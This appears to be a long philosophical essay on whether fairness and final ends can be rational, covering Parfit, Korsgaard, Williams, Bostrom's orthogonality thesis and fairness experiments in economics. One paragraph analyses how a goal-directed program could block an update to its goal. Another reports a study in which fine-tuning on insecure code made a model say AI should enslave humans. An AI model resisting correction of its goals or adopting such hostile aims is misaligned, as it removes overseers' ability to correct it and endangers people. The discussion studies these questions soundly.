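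Street's paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" asks us to imagine the man in detail. Richard Yetter Chappell describes Street's two versions of him in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday to spare his later selves a smaller pain, and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, so the earlier self may be wronging someone rather than reasoning badly. In the other version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. He resembles a monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals, and perhaps he does not really suffer.

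Chappell objects that the monk-like man's pain is no longer the same experience on different days, so he may simply prefer to have his pains when they don't trouble him. To isolate the date, Chappell offers him two options, using a machine that can produce any experience:

- intense suffering on a Tuesday, during which he will falsely believe that it is Wednesday and so will not detach himself
- moderate suffering on a Wednesday.

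If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he chooses the greater suffering purely because of its date, and Chappell thinks this makes him as irrational as he first seemed.

Chappell's version is the better test, but his verdict still rests on intuition. Street can reply that the man is coherent and very unlike us. She says much the same about an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people above all else and has no conflicting aim. A reader's comment on exapologist's blog (2013) reports her suggestion that we set aside intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from what someone has reason to do overall. Caligula could then be extremely wicked without making a mistake in reasoning, much like Hume's sensible knave.

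Suppose Parfit is right about Tuesdays. Someone's sense of justice could be arbitrary in a similar way. Imagine that Ben's home flooded on a Tuesday and Ana's and Cleo's on a Wednesday, and that an arbitrator pays in proportion to loss but ignores Tuesday losses. She counts losses of 16,000 and pays 9,000 to Ana, 3,000 to Cleo and nothing to Ben. Formal justice permits this as long as she treats every Tuesday loss the same way. If arbitrary distinctions are irrational, so is her criterion. This would refute instrumentalism, but it would not help us choose between proportion, equality and need, because there is something to be said for each.

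Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, considers whether a similar argument could also count against selfishness. He describes a man called Proximus, who cares less about pains the further off they are, and often chooses a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one now. A believer in self-interest might object that a distant pain hurts just as much. Parfit calls this by far the best objection to Proximus, but a believer in self-interest cannot use it, because other people's pains hurt just as much too. If it is irrational to discount pain because of when somebody feels it, it may also be irrational to discount it because of who feels it. Selfishness would then be irrational, and rationality would require much of what justice requires.

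But most people care about when pain occurs. Parfit imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the previous day. A nurse says that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. He would much prefer the ten hours, because they would be over, and he expects most people to agree. If this preference is rational, timing can matter even though it makes no difference to how much a pain hurts. Philosophers still disagree about whether the preference is rational, and at least one has argued that reason cannot assess it. The argument against selfishness therefore needs an account of which differences are arbitrary, and egoists and utilitarians already disagree about that.

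### Why take the means to an end?

Most people find the rule "take the means to your ends" less puzzling than any claim about what our ends should be. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that the rule depends on such claims, because it could not bind anyone unless other principles directed us to adopt certain ends.

Suppose a woman decides to have a tooth treated but stays at home because she is afraid. If her end is simply whatever she wants most at the time, her end was to avoid the dentist, and staying at home was an effective means to it. On this account nobody could break the rule that people should take the means to their ends, so the rule could not guide anyone. She has made a mistake only if her end has some authority over her even when she would rather do something else. Korsgaard thinks it can have this authority only if there is a reason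 to have the end.

One can reply that the woman's commitment to the treatment is enough, whether or not the treatment is a good idea. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about this rule. We do not have to take the means to everything we desire, and this encourages us to suppose that the rule applies only to better ends. But bad people can also fail to take the means to their ends, as when a poisoner forgets to buy poison, and Raz points out that they are then irrational in the same way as people whose ends are good.

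But we don't want to say that the poisoner has a reason to buy poison. Wallace and John Broome avoid this by applying the rule to combinations of attitudes:

You ought (to take the means if you intend the end).

The rule requires only that the poisoner's intentions fit together. He can comply by giving up the murder, so it does not follow that he ought to buy the poison. The rule can hold even if reason cannot show which ends are good.

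Raz thinks this does not quite work. He argues that if the poisoner has a reason to comply with the whole rule, and buying poison is one way of complying, then the poisoner has *some* reason to buy poison. Raz acknowledges that his argument conflicts with a rule of inference that other philosophers accept, on which a reason to post a letter is also a reason to post it or burn it. Together, the rule and his argument would imply that we have a reason to burn the letter. He rejects the rule as unintuitive, but someone who accepts it can resist his objection to Broome and Wallace.

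Wallace also tries to explain the fault as a conflict between beliefs. If the hotel guest who sits singing on the windowsill during the fire intends to survive, he believes that he can. He also believes he can survive only if he intends to climb out, and he knows he has no such intention. These beliefs conflict, so an instrumentalist could treat his failure as epistemic. Raz doubts that this is the real fault, because a false belief that something is possible usually harms people by making them waste effort on it, and the guest is making no effort.

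Raz's own explanation is that the guest's capacity to respond to reasons isn't working properly. The same capacity can fail when people choose ends. One teacher believes that she ought to care how well she teaches, but does not. Another cares and knows that her students need comments on their essays, but never writes any. Raz attributes both failures to weakness of will, and notes that chronic indecision can also affect both ends and means. He concludes that there is no distinct instrumental rationality, only general standards of deliberation that apply to ends and means alike.

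If Raz is right, instrumentalists cannot accept reasoning about means and dismiss reasoning about ends as a different and more doubtful activity. But he says at the start that he assumes some reasons do not depend on our aims. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. Raz thinks she has a reason to buy food for the child whether or not she wants to feed it, and that people can be irrational if they miss a reason they could have recognised. An instrumentalist will call Annabel a terrible mother but deny that she has reasoned badly. The teachers' failures don't settle this, because each teacher falls short of a standard she accepts, and Annabel may accept no such standard.

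### Reasons a person could come to accept

Bernard Williams defended a broader version of Hume's view in "Internal and External Reasons", an essay he reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from his existing motivations, which include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires. Such deliberation corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol. A person may also discover a new reason by vividly imagining what an option would be like.

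Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Williams accepted that we can call him selfish and brutal, but denied that he has a reason to treat her better if nothing in his motivations would lead him to do so. On this view, people who insist that he has a reason are only using the word "reason" to bully him. Parfit disagreed, because he thought facts such as the wife's suffering give the husband a reason whatever he cares about.

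Korsgaard had found a gap in this kind of argument in 1986. Williams shows that a reason must be able to move a person who is thinking rationally. But if Kant was right that reason can move someone whatever he already wants, the husband's deliberation could lead him to treat his wife better. To rule out moral reasons that apply to everyone, Williams needs the further premise that reasoning can produce a new motive only out of an old one, which Kantians deny.

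Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that what we have reason to do in a situation is what we would want ourselves to do there if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to make her desires more unified, so that general desires explain and support particular ones. Smith argued that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Otherwise a reason for one person would not be a reason for another in the same circumstances, and they would not really be disagreeing about reasons.

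Smith pointed out how much people already agree about morality, and that argument has sometimes changed their minds, for example about slavery. This is some evidence of convergence, but people could have come to agree through trade, conquest or shared upbringing. His argument about what we mean also cannot show that convergence would happen. If it would not happen, on his account we are wrong to think there are reasons of this kind.

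We are supposing that the three arbitrators of the flood fund know all the facts and still disagree, however much they have reflected. Smith could fairly reply that this assumes he is wrong, since nobody has observed a fully rational person. But he would not have shown which arbitrator would change her mind, or what argument would persuade her.

### Reasoning about ends without proof

People often reason about their ends without trying to prove them, for example by making a vague end more specific. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson developed this idea as an alternative to treating all deliberation as a search for means. Suppose a retired nurse wants to be useful. Before she can look for means, she has to decide what would count as being useful. She considers joining a hospital committee, but realises that she wants to help people she can see. She then considers visiting patients,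 and finds that this fits her wish to keep using her skills. For her, being useful now consists of visiting patients, so visiting them is not a means to being useful.

She could do this well or badly. If she decided that being useful meant getting thanked, she would have replaced her aim instead of specifying it. An instrumentalist can answer that she has only found out what she wanted all along. That may be true in her case, but a person's original aim can be too vague to contain the answer. Still, she judges each proposal by other things she cares about, so this kind of reasoning would not give a purpose to someone who had none, or turn Caligula against torture.

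Reflective equilibrium also deals with conflicts between principles and judgements about cases. Suppose a woman has to divide 9,000 among three passengers after a bus crash. One has a broken leg that will cost 3,000 to treat, and the others are unhurt. She believes in equal shares, but she also believes the injured should get more.

1. She applies her principle, which gives each passenger 3,000. This contradicts her judgement about the injured.
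2. She asks which of the two she should change. With equal payments, the injured passenger would spend all her money on treatment while the others kept theirs. She finds this unacceptable, so she changes the principle: the passengers should have equal amounts left *after treatment*. This gives the injured passenger 5,000 and the others 2,000 each.
3. She tries the new principle on a harder case, in which treatment costs 9,000. The injured passenger now gets everything. At first this seems unfair to the others. But when she asks what they have lost, she decides that she was thinking of the fund as a prize. This time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.
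4. She looks for a reason behind the principle. She concludes that she cared about equal shares because everyone's welfare matters equally, which also explains why she wanted to give the injured more.

The process is a bit like drawing a curve through uncertain measurements, where one sometimes redraws the curve and sometimes rejects a measurement. She began with two beliefs that contradicted each other as she had stated them, and ended with a view that explains both. If someone pointed out a case she had overlooked, she would have a reason to think again. That seems to be reasoning about fairness, even though no step is a proof.

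Another person could start with the same two beliefs and reach a different conclusion. If he were surest that a gift should be the same for everyone, he would pay each passenger 3,000 and argue that the bus company, not the fund, should pay for treatment. His view is no less coherent than hers. The coherent Caligula could also adjust his principles and judgements until they fitted together. Defenders of the method can exclude judgements made in anger or from self-interest, but this will not necessarily exclude those of a calm person with horrible values.

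Instrumentalists can accept most of this, since they usually accept requirements of coherence. Few people start with coherent values, so most of us have plenty to reason about. But when two people can each make their values coherent in a different way, the requirement of coherence does not settle which of them should yield.

### Standards that belong to traditions

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought such disagreements persist because people reason by different standards. In *After Virtue* (1981) he describes a man who has struggled to save for a small house, his children's education and his parents' medical care. Rising taxes threaten this, and he considers them unjust because he believes he is entitled to what he has earned. Another man is struck by how arbitrarily wealth and opportunity are distributed, and thinks justice requires taxes to pay for redistribution. MacIntyre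 says the first man appeals to entitlement and the second to need, and that their society has no agreed way of weighing one against the other.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended the point to rationality itself. He argued that people learn how to reason about justice within a tradition, such as the one that descends from Aristotle, and that no standard of practical reason is independent of all traditions. He considered liberalism another tradition, although liberals often present its standards as neutral. On this view, the question of whether justice is rational is incomplete unless it specifies which tradition's standards apply.

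MacIntyre denied that this makes every tradition as good as any other. A tradition can fail by its own standards when its members recognise problems they cannot solve. They may then find that a rival tradition solves those problems and also explains why their own could not. It would then be rational for them to change their minds, even without a neutral judge. This is an attractive account of how someone can lose an argument about values, but the traditions must share at least some standards for explanations if the members are to recognise that the rival's explanation is better. And if two traditions each cope well with their own problems, MacIntyre gives neither side a reason to change its mind, and the two men arguing about taxes might always be in that position.

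### Three people and a pie

The same dispute came up among people thinking about how to build artificial minds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue on the website LessWrong, describes three people who meet in a forest and find a blueberry pie. Yancy says that a fair division gives each of them a third. Zaire says that it gives him half, because he is hungry. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie but wants to settle the disagreement fairly too, by averaging everyone's proposal. This gives Zaire

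(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 14/36

and the others 11/36 each. Zaire asks why Yancy's view should count twice just because two people hold it. Yancy objects that Zaire would get extra pie merely for asking for more. If he had demanded the whole pie, averaging would have given him 5/9 of it.

Yancy thinks a fair division is an equal one, whether or not anyone agrees, so a society in which everybody accepted that women should get less pie would still divide it unfairly. Xannon doubts that fairness can exist anywhere except in people's minds. But if "fair" just means "what everyone agrees is fair", the definition does not specify what people are supposed to agree about. Zaire thinks people use the word "fair" to get more pie. He says that if Yancy means an equal division, she could call it that.

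In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who ask "Friendly to who?" when someone proposes to build a friendly artificial intelligence, because they suspect that any such design just imposes its makers' values. He wanted to show that moving to a higher-level procedure doesn't always avoid the need to choose a standard, since people can dispute the procedure too. This is a good argument against Xannon, but it doesn't establish that the standard should be equal shares. One reader pointed out that nobody would think it fair to give everyone an equal amount of insulin. Yudkowsky later accepted that there are more complicated ways to divide things fairly, though he thought equal shares had the practical advantage of leaving people less to argue about.

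When he returned to the pie in a later essay, readers argued about whether "fair" has to mean "fair according to someone". "Delicious" seems to work that way, since food that is delicious to one person can be disgusting to another. One reader thought "fair" did too, because people's ideas of fairness differ. Another replied that people also disagree about whether the Earth is more than 6,000 years old, and this does not make its age a matter of taste. He thought that once we say exactly what we mean by "fair", we can discuss it as objectively as prime numbers, even with people who dislike it. The first reader answered that this would give Zaire no reason to adopt someone else's definition.

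Both had a point, because they were discussing different questions. The second reader was right that disagreement alone does not make fairness relative. But even if "fair" means "equal" no matter who is judging, Zaire could admit that his proposal is unfair and still want half the pie. To call him irrational, we would need to show that reason requires him to care about fairness, which no definition of "fair" can establish.

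### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction about machines in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have the only final goal of counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows exceptions, since a very simple mind might be unable to represent a complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

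The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It is easily confused with the instrumentalist claim that no final goal is irrational, but it can be true even if that claim is false. Suppose that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. A brilliant chess player could still have that indifference, and could carefully schedule his pain for Tuesdays.

A simple program for the flood fund works the same way. It lists all 7,381 ways of dividing 12,000 among three people in multiples of 100, scores each one, and picks the one with the highest score. If the score is minus the gap between the largest and smallest payments, the program gives everyone 4,000. If a programmer changes the score to Ana's payment, it gives Ana the whole fund. The search works equally well in both cases, even if the second goal is irrational.

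Bostrom wrote that his orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. It could be true even if there were moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, as long as a machine could be excellent at choosing means while lacking some other part of rationality. The thesis could also be false even if no goal were irrational, because every process able to produce intelligent minds might also give them some concern for others. So we can't use the thesis to show that values can't be rational or irrational.

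Critics have argued that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow. In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that machines will surpass us, they mean general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about one's goals, but when they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at choosing means. The critics argue that a machine that could reason about everything else could presumably also reason about whether paperclips are worth making.

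It presumably could, but we don't know that it would then stop making paperclips. On Williams's view, its deliberation would have to start from what it already cared about, which might only be paperclips. On Parfit's view, some facts would count against its goal, but he did not claim that everyone responds to the reasons they have. Leonard Dung's "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (2024) rejects the argument that if there are moral truths, and moral beliefs motivate, a superintelligence must have good goals. A machine might know what people call wrong without making any moral judgements of its own, and then it would have no moral beliefs to motivate it.

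In "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler criticised Bostrom's companion claim that an intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Broome and Wallace's rule has the same consequence, since an agent can comply with it by abandoning the end. But suppose that a program's goal is an equal division of next year's flood fund, and it can foresee that an update will make it favour Ana. Blocking the update is a means to a goal it has now. So the argument shows that changing a goal need not be irrational in itself, but not that an intelligent machine would let anybody change its goals.

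A 2026 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature*, bears on which combinations of skills and goals developers are likely to produce. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The examples did not discuss morality. Afterwards the model gave malicious or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples explained that they wanted the flawed code for a security class, the trained model did not behave this way.

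A critic could take this as evidence that the traits of such models are connected, so that developers cannot change a model's behaviour in one area without affecting it elsewhere. That is a reason to doubt that all the combinations in Bostrom's thesis are equally likely in practice. It does not count against the thesis itself, because the model could still write code and answer questions fluently after its answers became hostile.

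## Experiments on whether acting from fairness is irrational

Philosophers have mostly used invented people, such as a coherent Caligula who loves torture, to argue about final values. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied real people who give up money rather than accept an unfair division. Most economic models had assumed that rational people pursue only their own material gain, so this behaviour looked like a mistake.

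### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Both get the proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if she rejects. If the sum is 10, a responder who cares only about money should accept an offer of 1, since 1 is more than nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

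Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, reported the first experiment, with sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the results. The 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

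Thousands of experiments followed. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, which responders almost always accept, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. Larger sums make little difference. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth about three months of the subjects' income, 57 per cent of proposers still offered 40 to 50 per cent.

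A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. If her aim is to have as much money as possible, she has ignored an obvious way to get more. One possible explanation was inexperience. In 1985 the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested a longer game, in which a responder who rejected the first offer could propose a division of a second sum, a quarter the size of the first. A selfish proposer with 100 to divide should offer about 25, because the responder could get almost that much by refusing. Binmore and his colleagues concluded that people came reasonably close to such predictions after a little learning. But Güth and Kocher report that later experiments with alternating offers hardly ever agreed with the theory. They also argue that confusion cannot explain why people so often reject substantial offers. In their view, the results count against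 the assumption that people care only about their own payoff, but not necessarily against rationality in a broader sense.

The rejections are better evidence for this than the generous offers, because a perfectly selfish proposer might make the same offers. Responders reject low offers so often that a proposer makes the most money by offering about 40 per cent or half.

### A utility function for fairness

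Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, kept the usual assumption that people are rational and changed only what they care about. For two players who receive x₁ and x₂, they give the first player the utility

U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first term is her own money. The second subtracts something if she has less than the other player, and the third does so if she has more. α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that it is no larger than α because most people dislike being behind more than being ahead.

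Suppose a responder is offered 2 out of 10, and α measures how much she dislikes having less than the proposer. If she accepts, she has 2 and the proposer has 8, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she rejects, both have nothing and her utility is 0. She should therefore reject the offer if α is above 1/3. If α is 1/2, for example, accepting would be irrational because it would give her a utility of −1. Rejecting would be irrational if α were 0, because she would care only about money and accepting would give her a utility of 2. In general, she rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α), which is 30 per cent if α is 0.75.

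A proposer can make a similar calculation. Keeping 8 and giving 2 is worth 8 − 6β to him, and an equal split is worth 5. If β is above 1/2, he prefers the equal split even if the responder would accept less.

The function suits instrumentalists, since it gives no reason to have a high α or a low one. A critic could say that α measures envy and has little to do with justice, because the players care only about their own position relative to others. For example, if an arbitrator of the flood fund takes nothing for herself and compares her 0 with what Ana, Ben and Cleo receive, the three gaps always add up to 12,000. By Fehr and Schmidt's function, every division is then equally good to her, so the function leaves out what the arbitrators disagree about.

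### Could any behaviour count as rational?

No single choice can show that someone is irrational, because one can always write down a utility function that the choice maximises. If a responder rejects an offer of 2, an economist can say that she dislikes being behind, and if she accepts it, that she likes money. Even if she burned the money, he could say that she likes watching it burn. A claim about her utility becomes testable only when it also has to fit her other choices.

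Fehr and Schmidt's function passed one such test. In a market game, nine proposers make offers and one responder may accept only the highest. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the proposers should bid until the responder gets everything, even if they all hate inequality. No proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by outbidding the others. In experiments in four countries, offers reached this level within five or six rounds. The same function therefore fits equal splits in one game and extremely unequal ones in another.

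In an experiment published in 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let the proposer choose between only two offers. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the experimenters varied the other.

| What the proposer could have chosen instead (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
| 8, 2 (no real alternative) | 18% |
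| 10, 0 | 9% |

The payoffs from accepting are the same in every row, so a responder with a fixed α should make the same choice each time. Many responders evidently also cared about what they could infer about the proposer from the offer. Fehr and Schmidt had acknowledged that intentions matter but left them out to keep the function simple.

A more general test is whether *any* stable preference could explain a person's choices. Economists had long applied this test to shopping, and Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied it to giving in *Giving According to GARP*. GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition on choices made at different prices. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student. A token might be worth two points if kept and one if given away, or the reverse, so the price of giving varied. Each student made eight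 or eleven of these decisions, and the experimenters carried out one of them, paying ten cents a point.

An invented student with 60 tokens shows what an inconsistency looks like:

- When tokens are worth two points to her and one to the other person, she keeps 10 and passes 50. She gets 20 points and the other person gets 50.
- When tokens are worth one point to her and two to the other person, she keeps 50 and passes 10. She gets 50 points and the other person gets 20.

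Each time, she could have chosen the division she chose the other time and had 15 tokens left to share out. If she would rather use the spare tokens than waste them, she must prefer each division to the other, which is impossible.

Of the 176 students, 18 made inconsistent choices, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three of those cases as serious. To check that the test was not too easy to pass, they simulated people who choose at random, and 78 per cent of them failed with eight decisions and 95 per cent with eleven. In two earlier tests with consumer goods such as Coca-Cola and video games, between 30 and 95 per cent of people were inconsistent, but those tests involved eight goods, which gave people more to keep track of.

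The students were consistent in different ways. Forty always kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever could get more points from them. In a further test, 23 per cent gave up some of their own money to reduce somebody else's. Their preferences could also be consistent, so a consistent preference is not necessarily a kind one.

In a deeper version of the objection, the invented student could say that she values the sacrifice, so giving 50 points when she must give up many of her own is a different act from giving 50 when she must give up few. If she may always redescribe her options like this, no set of choices can be inconsistent. To apply the test, we have to decide beforehand which differences between outcomes count. It seems reasonable to count what the proposer could have offered instead, as many of Falk's responders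 did, and unreasonable to count the day of the week, but the requirement of consistency is not enough to settle this. The experiments show that people can pursue fairness as coherently as they pursue money, given an ordinary view about which outcomes are the same.

### The same facts and different criteria

The ultimatum game is a poor test of which fairness criteria people hold, because nobody has earned the money and an equal split seems the obvious fair division. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) used a game that left more room for disagreement about what was fair. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each. The students chose how much to invest, and each investment doubled or quadrupled at random. The experimenters then paired the students, told each student how much the other had invested and at what rate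 of return, and asked both to propose a division of the total.

Suppose one student invests 200 and it quadruples to 800, while the other invests 100 and it doubles to 200. They have 1,000 to divide.

| Criterion | What it counts | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing but being a participant | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | How much each chose to invest | 667 | 333 |
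| Libertarian | What each investment produced | 800 | 200 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. They needed a statistical model because the students were dividing money between themselves and another person, so their offers reflected both what they thought fair and what they wanted for themselves. Thirty-one per cent of the proposals left the other person with nothing, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three criteria required. The experimenters separated self-interest from views about fairness by looking at how offers varied across situations.

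Later experiments removed the conflict of interest by using spectators who divide money between other people, as the flood arbitrators do. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians, even in identical situations. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Luck or merit?*. Each spectator could redistribute money between two real workers, one of whom had a $6 bonus and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that the more productive worker had earned the bonus, and others that a lottery had assigned it. For a third group, a lottery also assigned the bonus, but half of any money they moved was lost.

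In Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average inequality that spectators left in place was 0.366 when it came from luck and 0.678 when it came from merit, on a scale where 0 means equal pay and 1 means that one worker keeps everything. For a $6 bonus, that is a split of about $4.10 and $1.90 for luck, and $5.03 and $0.97 for merit. Making redistribution wasteful raised the figure for luck only to 0.417. According to *Fairness Across the World*, people in different countries disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Many people in China and India accept it, while the view that only merit justifies inequality is most common in the West.

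These spectators knew how the workers got the money, so different beliefs about the source of the inequality do not explain the pattern. Outside the laboratory, such beliefs might often explain why people accept different amounts of inequality. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, study people who want to reward merit but are unsure where an inequality came from. Suppose that half of all bonuses are earned and half are luck, and that a report which is right four times in five says this bonus was earned. The chance that it was earned is then 80 per cent. A spectator who treats the report as certain makes an epistemic mistake, but one who ignores it because she always divides equally does not. A survey that recorded only how much inequality each spectator accepts would not show this difference.

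Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, could not place 44.3 per cent of their MBA students under any of the three criteria. These students also cared much more about wasteful redistribution than Americans in general do. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that within countries richer people are more likely to think that merit justifies inequality. So a person's position in life may still influence her criterion when she has no stake in the decision.

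The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found even larger differences when they took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies, in a study first published in 2001. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, who farm and forage in the Amazon, the average offer was 26 per cent and responders rejected one of 21 offers. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, the average offer was about 58 per cent. Some of the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, which Fehr and Schmidt's function does not allow. Henrich and his colleagues pointed out that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it, so a responder might refuse 6 out of 10 to avoid the debt. Offers were generally higher in societies where people bought and sold more, and where their work depended more on cooperation.

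This variety counts against Hume's expectation that the feeling of humanity is the same in everyone, at least where people divide money. It counts less against Michael Smith's claim that fully rational people would agree, because nobody in these experiments had deliberated as fully as his claim requires. Even if a large majority favoured one criterion, that would not show that it is the right one.

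### Whether arguments change what people value

Some differences in which inequalities people accept appear early. The economist Bertil Tungodden told Science Norway, in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, that five-year-olds in China accept almost as much inequality from luck as Chinese adults do, while Norwegian children accept roughly none. But a criterion learned early may still change. A study that Tungodden and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2010 found that most Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds divided money equally whatever each person had achieved, while older teenagers were much more willing to reward achievement. The study compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time, but they were so close in age that a generational difference seems unlikely to explain the result.

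The best evidence that philosophical teaching can change behaviour comes from Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who assigned 1,332 American students to a class discussion about either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Beforehand, 52 per cent of the larger campus food purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group and 29 per cent of the charity group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical.

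The students may have changed their values, but they may also have learned facts about farms that mattered to values they already had. An experiment by Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante shows that information can have a lasting effect. A talk to students about meat's effects on the climate and health reduced the share of their meals with meat by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. Hume could easily explain this, because the talk corrected beliefs about causes and effects.

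The evidence that arguments work is weaker for charitable giving. Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May ran four experiments in which online participants read an argument for charity, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or an unrelated text. Out of a possible $10, people who read the story, with or without the argument, gave about $1 more than people who read only the argument. Those who read only the argument gave about as much as those who read the unrelated text. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later held a contest for a more effective argument, and the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, raised donations. It describes children going blind from a preventable infection, so it may work partly as a story does.

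Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found something similar in door-to-door canvassing. Canvassers who gave voters only arguments about unauthorised immigrants had no measurable effect on their attitudes. When the canvassers also exchanged personal stories without judging the voter, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. An effect of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Reason may still have played a part in this change. On Bernard Williams's view, vividly imagining a situation can be part of sound deliberation, so someone who has never imagined an immigrant's life may have deliberated badly before she heard the story.

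In seven experiments with 6,261 people, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked some participants what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected by a decision, and then asked for a moral judgement about it. In one case the choice was whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants who had first answered the question about equal chances were more likely to favour saving the larger number. The question is close to Harsanyi's thought experiment, and the result suggests that people can revise a moral judgement by reasoning, without learning anything new about the case. The experiments do not establish whether the change was an improvement. A critic of Harsanyi could still say that the question misled participants, because nobody really has an equal chance of being the person sacrificed.

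### What people say about punishment

Judgements about punishment allow a comparison between people's stated reasons and their choices. In 2002, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson described crimes to participants and varied details such as how serious the offence was and how hard such offences are to detect. Seriousness affects what the offender deserves, while difficulty of detection matters for deterrence, since a penalty that is rarely imposed may need to be heavier to discourage anyone. Participants gave heavier sentences for more serious crimes but took almost no account of how hard the crimes were to detect. In one experiment with 351 people, participants expressed strong support for deterrence and then set sentences that seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

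If these people were really trying to deter crime, they chose poor means and were instrumentally irrational. If they were trying to give offenders what they deserved, their sentences made sense, but they had misdescribed their own values. The sentences alone do not show which is true.

In a 2014 experiment, Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr let people pay to punish someone who had treated another person unfairly. In one version of the game, the offender would never learn of the punishment, so it could not deter future unfairness. Both victims and outside observers still often paid. Hobbes would have called this contrary to reason, because it aims at no future good. But a victim who dislikes having less than the offender might still choose to pay. By Fehr and Schmidt's function, someone with an α of 1/2 will give up a dollar if doing so takes more than three dollars from a person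 who has more than she does, whether or not that person ever finds out why. Participants who said they wanted to deter unfairness tended to punish in ways that could deter it, but whether participants said they wanted retribution did not predict whether they paid for hidden punishment.

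## Computers as judges, from the dispute of 1976 to risk scores

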